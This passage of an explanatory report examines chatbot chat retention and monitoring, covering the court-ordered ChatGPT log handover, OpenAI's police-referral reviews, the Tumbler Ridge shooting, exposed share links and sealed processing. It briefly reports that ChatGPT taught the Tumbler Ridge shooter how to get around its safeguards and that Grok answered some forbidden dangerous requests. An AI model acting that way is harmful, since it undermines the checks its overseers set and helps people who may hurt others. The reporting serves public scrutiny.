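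The handover was a much narrower disclosure than a leak, because only the plaintiffs' lawyers and expert analysts could see the chats. Kriger, though critical of how much OpenAI stores, could not imagine the lawyers trying to identify anyone. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, warned in Bloomberg Law against over-dramatising the handover, which was for analysis and would not make the chats public.

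The case is stronger evidence about what OpenAI chooses to keep. The company held tens of billions of logs "in the ordinary course of business", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The preservation order did not create that collection, and a shorter retention period would have left the plaintiffs fewer logs to request.

#### The further 88 million

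On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Added to the earlier 20 million, they make the total of 108 million that Christakis gives.

An order to produce chats does not prove that anyone has received them. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the parties still had to discuss the handover and its privacy safeguards in a confidential conference.

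By July the news organisations were asking the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of destroying ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Privacy advocates can therefore criticise a company facing such a lawsuit for keeping chats while its opponents in court criticise it for deleting them. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting in early November 2026 for a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a full trial.

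## The case for keeping and checking chats, tested against the leaks

Some people use chatbots to plan violence, and a provider can catch them only by examining what they write. This is one of the main reasons companies give for storing chats for a time and letting staff read some of them.

### Why a provider might need to read older chats

Someone who asks a chatbot how a past attack unfolded may be a student, a novelist or a person planning another attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) argues that a message can seem harmless on its own while a pattern across several conversations points to danger. A provider that deleted every chat as soon as it ended could not detect such a pattern.

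*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes how police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, a fuller record might have helped the defence as well as the police.

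Software has to do the first check, because no staff could read every chat. But very few users are planning violence, so even accurate software will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider receives a million chats a day, ten of them from people planning an attack. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless chats. It then raises about 1,009 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false. A provider that acted on these alarms without reading the chats would ban or report more than a hundred harmless users for every dangerous one. These figures are invented, but they show why OpenAI has people check what its software flags.

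Investigators may also need a record after a crime. The Washington Post found a dozen instances of chatbot transcripts in public court records over two years, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Many came from searches of users' own devices, so investigators do not always need to ask the provider. But a chatbot app usually displays the history stored on the provider's servers, so a phone search may find less once the provider has deleted it.

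### How OpenAI decides whether to call the police

OpenAI's post about users in distress, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), describes its review system. When the company detects someone who seems to be planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, OpenAI may tell the police. It said it was not reporting users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

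The announcement angered many people. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would work out where a user was, and how it would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get armed police sent to that person's home. Other critics expected the monitoring to expand under government pressure, or feared that police would make a mental health crisis worse.

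By April 2026 OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a referral. Reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users can appeal against a ban. Neither the 2025 post nor the 2026 one explains how long OpenAI needs to keep chats for this work.

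OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how many conversations they came from. The figure shows that OpenAI uses its referral system, but not how often the referrals are right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to specific measures.

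### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Software had flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered a ban and a police referral. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. The messages mentioned gun violence, and employees discussed alerting the police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

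British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police, and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation, but if it is true, the reviewers recognised the danger.

#### What changed afterwards

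O'Leary told the government that OpenAI would report the same account under its newer criteria. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to look again at messages it had flagged over the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the company's new protocols. According to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, OpenAI promised a report on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders.

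The federal government's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would have a regulator advise online services on when to notify the RCMP about content suggesting that someone will kill or seriously harm another person, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, would also require chatbot services to take emergency measures for crisis intervention. Culture minister Marc Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a House of Commons committee, media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) reported in December in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*.

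Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a lower threshold for reporting to police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he warns that it could expose innocent users to police investigations, and that the same reasoning would apply to email and text messages. He wants companies to publish their criteria and the number of referrals they make each year. That would help outsiders judge the policy, though they would also need to know how many referrals proved mistaken.

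In May 2026, Canada's privacy regulators finished an investigation into how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. Asked about Tumbler Ridge, the federal commissioner said a company's duty to disclose risks was "a separate issue" that Parliament might take up, according to paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). The regulators gave OpenAI three months to notify users that their chats may be reviewed.

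Keeping chats does little for public accountability if the company alone decides who can read them. OpenAI refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chats. British Columbia's privacy commissioner then ordered the company to produce information about its practices and its chatbot's interactions with her, and OpenAI is challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In September an American journalist revealed some of the chats, which showed that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

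#### Why the case says little about everyone else's chats

OpenAI detected the shooter's first account eight months before the shooting, and people reviewed it. The company then failed by deciding not to call the police and later by not noticing her second account. Storing every user's chats for longer would not have changed that decision. To recognise a returning banned user, a company needs identifying details of the people it has banned, which is far less data than everyone's conversations.

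The case does support keeping the chats of banned users. If OpenAI had deleted the first account's chats after 30 days, it could not have supplied them to investigators after the shooting. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI already makes an exception for banned accounts and may keep their data even after the user deletes it.

### Misuse in the exposed Grok chats

Supporters of monitoring can also cite the leaks as evidence that people ask chatbots for dangerous help and that built-in refusals do not always work. The Grok conversations that Forbes found on Google included such requests, which xAI's terms forbid, and Grok had answered some of them.

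But the pages do not show whether xAI had already detected these users, or how many were only testing the chatbot. Better refusals would also be a more direct remedy, since they stop the help before it reaches the user and do not depend on a stored chat. A company still has to review some real conversations, though, to learn where its refusals fail.

### Would less storage or less review have stopped the leaks?

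The table applies the critics' two remedies to six exposures. Answers marked with a dagger (†) are inferred from how the exposure happened, and the others are based on published accounts.

| Exposure | Did the user publish the chat? | Would shorter retention have helped? | Did human review play a part? | What would have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 bug | No | Slightly: fewer old titles to expose, but no protection for new messages or payment details † | None reported | Checking that cached data belonged to the user requesting it † |
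| Meta AI | Yes, though many seem not to have realised | Only if the limit also covered public posts † | None reported | A clear warning before posting † |
| ChatGPT | Yes, by creating a link and ticking a box about web searches | Only if the limit also covered shared copies † | None reported | Not offering the search option † |
| Grok | The user created a link, without a warning about search engines | Only if the limit also covered shared copies † | None reported | A noindex instruction that crawlers could read † |
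| Claude | The user created a link, which someone may then have posted | Only if the limit also covered shared copies † | None reported | A readable noindex instruction, or a login for visitors † |
| 302.ai | No † | Yes, if some of the logs were old † | None reported | Closing the storage area to outsiders † |

In four of the six cases, the chat was exposed through a copy made for other people to read. Deleting the private original sooner would not necessarily remove that copy, but a time limit on the copy could help. Some Grok chats had been on Google for at least seven months when Forbes reported on them. If their links had expired after 30 days, many of those pages would have closed earlier. Users who wanted a permanent page could still choose one.

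The column on human review cannot show how often employees misuse access to private chats. Reporters found most of the six leaks because the chats were on the open web, and an employee's misuse of private chats would leave nothing there to find.

### Keeping only the flagged chats

A provider could scan each chat as it arrives, keep the ones its software flags and delete the rest soon afterwards. Anthropic already does something similar for users who don't let it train on their chats.

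This approach stores far less than keeping every chat for years. Suppose a provider receives a million chats a day, flags 1,009 of them and applies Anthropic's limits of 30 days for ordinary chats and two years for flagged ones. It would hold 30 million ordinary chats plus about 737,000 flagged ones, an increase of 2.5%.

With a 30-day limit, providers would still miss some slow-moving plans. In the Brazilian case, the alleged conversations lasted two months, so the first month's chats would have been deleted by the end unless one of them had triggered a flag in time.

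The provider also could not recheck old chats with better software. It could still give flagged messages the second look Solomon requested, but nobody could look again at a dangerous chat that the software had passed as harmless. To estimate how many dangerous chats the software misses, the provider would have to review a sample of unflagged chats before deleting them.

OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account only after it had her name. If nothing in that account had triggered a flag, a policy of keeping only flagged chats could have left the police with few of its chats.

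In the invented example, 99% of the flagged chats are false alarms from harmless people, and the provider keeps those chats longest because they look worrying. A breach of this small collection could also hurt the people in it more than a breach of ordinary chats would.

A company could reduce that risk by deleting the text and keeping only a numerical risk score for each chat. Anthropic keeps its safety scores for seven years. A run of high scores might reveal a pattern, but without the text a reviewer could not tell whether the software had, for example, wrongly rated a novelist's questions as risky.

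### Chats the provider cannot read

The messaging app Signal encrypts messages so that even the company carrying them can't read them. Chatbot conversations are harder to protect because a computer has to read the question to answer it. Sealed processing runs the chatbot on hardware built so that the provider can't see the conversation.

On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that works on this principle. Christakis calls it the first mass-market example of confidentiality that depends on a system's design and not on a company's promise. The first part of the study had proposed the same idea under the name Sealed Mode. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

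1. The user's phone asks the server to prove which software it is running. The sealed hardware answers with a digital signature that the phone can check.
2. If the phone recognises the software as an approved version, it encrypts the message so that only the sealed hardware can open it.
3. The hardware decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the answer. The provider's staff and its other computers see only scrambled data.
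4. The phone decrypts the answer and displays it.

Users still have to trust the hardware maker and whoever checked the software. But if the seal holds, the provider has no readable chat to give a court, show a reviewer or lose in a breach. Sealing does not protect what appears on the user's screen. Police who search an unlocked phone can read whatever the app displays, and a user who publishes a chat still exposes it. Sealing would therefore not have prevented people from posting to Meta's public feed by mistake.

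If chats had been sealed, OpenAI could not have flagged, reviewed and banned Van Rootselaar's first account as it did, because it would have been unable to read the messages. In a sealed chat, the model can still refuse a request or suggest a crisis line, since both happen inside the hardware. A provider could also run its detection software there. But sending an alarming conversation to reviewers would unseal the chat, and reviewers who received only an alert could not check whether it was false.

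Christakis sees this as a new form of the long dispute over encrypted messaging. Unlike a messaging company, which only carries what people write to each other, a chatbot provider has a product that writes half of the conversation. That product could be helping someone plan an attack, and the company would be unable to read its replies.
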